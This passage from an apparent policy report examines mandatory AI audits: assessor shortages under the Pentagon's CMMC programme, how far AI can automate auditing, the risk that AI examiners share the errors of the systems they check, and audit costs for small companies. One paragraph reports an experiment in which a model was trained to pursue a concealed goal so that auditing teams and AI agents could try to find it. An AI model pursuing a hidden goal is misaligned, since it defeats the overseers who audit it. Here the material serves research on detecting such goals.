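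The department therefore again relies mostly on contractors' self-assessments. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted their accuracy. Most respondents to an industry survey reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* were still working towards certification or already had it.

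A late suspension also makes the next shortage more likely. Firms that trained assessors for November lost much of the expected demand and will be slower to hire for the next deadline. The EU's delay to its high-risk AI rules may have the same effect on certifiers. A safer plan would start with perhaps 1,000 of the riskiest contractors and add more as assessors qualify, so that demand never depends on a single date.

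The Illinois audits are unlikely to create a queue like this, because they cover only a handful of developers. A law that requires an outside audit of every hiring tool or every high-risk system is much more likely to create one.

### How far AI can do the auditing

Software already does part of the work. It can generate test cases, grade answers, compare logs and draft reports. Groves and colleagues describe dashboards that collect a company's data and automatically report on its compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act. METR had an AI model do much of the reading in its review of the Hugging Face attack.

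AI can also look for hidden faults. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three did, but the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. In a later experiment, an AI agent identified the goal in 13 per cent of its attempts, or 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Today's models are far more capable, so those rates probably understate what AI auditors can now do. But Anthropic had planted this fault and could check whether the auditors had found it, whereas in a real audit nobody knows how many faults remain.

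No published study appears to have measured how much time or money AI saves over a whole AI audit. A rough calculation suggests that the time saved is limited. Suppose a 400-hour audit includes 250 hours of reading and testing and 150 hours of interviews, judgement and discussion with the client. If AI cuts the 250 hours to 50 but staff need 40 more to check its work, the audit takes 240 hours, a saving of 40 per cent. Even if reading and testing took no staff time, 150 hours would remain.

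Computing can also be expensive. The model access METR used in its review was worth more than the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire limited audit.

A bigger concern is that an AI examiner, like the AI judges that grade test answers, may share the faults of the system it examines. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

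If two AI examiners each miss 10 per cent of faults and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 1 per cent. But if the second misses half of the faults that the first misses, together they miss 5 per cent. Choosing a model from a different developer as the second examiner may help a little, but auditors should also plant known faults to measure what the AI examiners miss.

Automation is therefore most useful for work that a person can check quickly. If an AI examiner reports that an approval is missing from meeting minutes, an auditor can confirm it in about a minute, but the auditor would have to read all 50,000 pages to confirm that they contain no other problem.

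### Small companies and dominant auditors

Audits cost small companies more in proportion to their size, because much of the work is the same for any client. The Defense Department estimated in its 2024 rule that a second-level private assessment would cost about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one, including the company's own time and two yearly confirmations. Spread over three years, that is 3.5 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 million a year and about 0.004 per cent for one that takes in $1 billion. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers.

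Preparing for an audit can cost more than the audit itself. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. At that cost, a start-up with one hiring tool might abandon the tool or sell it to a larger competitor that already has such a system.

Employers that use the same hiring tool can lower their costs by sharing an audit. If 200 employers split a $120,000 audit of the tool, each pays $600. Each would still need a smaller check of its own settings and cut-off score, which the shared audit does not cover.

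Mandatory audits could also push small auditors out of the market. A large firm can more easily afford secure rooms, liability insurance and recognition in several countries, and a cautious board may prefer a well-known firm. Three accountancy firms carried out nearly all the first-round audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, even though specialist firms might have been better at testing the algorithms.

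Concentration has some benefits, since a big firm can train staff and compare many clients. But it leaves companies with fewer auditors who have no conflict of interest, and the same blind spot can affect most of the market. It also makes firms harder to punish. In 2005, KPMG admitted helping wealthy Americans evade tax and agreed to pay $456 million, but prosecutors deferred the criminal charge. A conviction could have destroyed the firm, as it had Arthur Andersen, and left only three large accountancy firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies.

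One way to keep smaller auditors in business is to have two firms share an audit. France requires this for companies that publish consolidated accounts. An AI developer could hire a large accountancy firm to examine its records and a small specialist to test its models, with both signing the report. This would cost more because the firms would have to coordinate and review each other's work. But the specialist would gain experience with a leading developer, and if a regulator had to suspend the larger firm, another auditor would already know the client.
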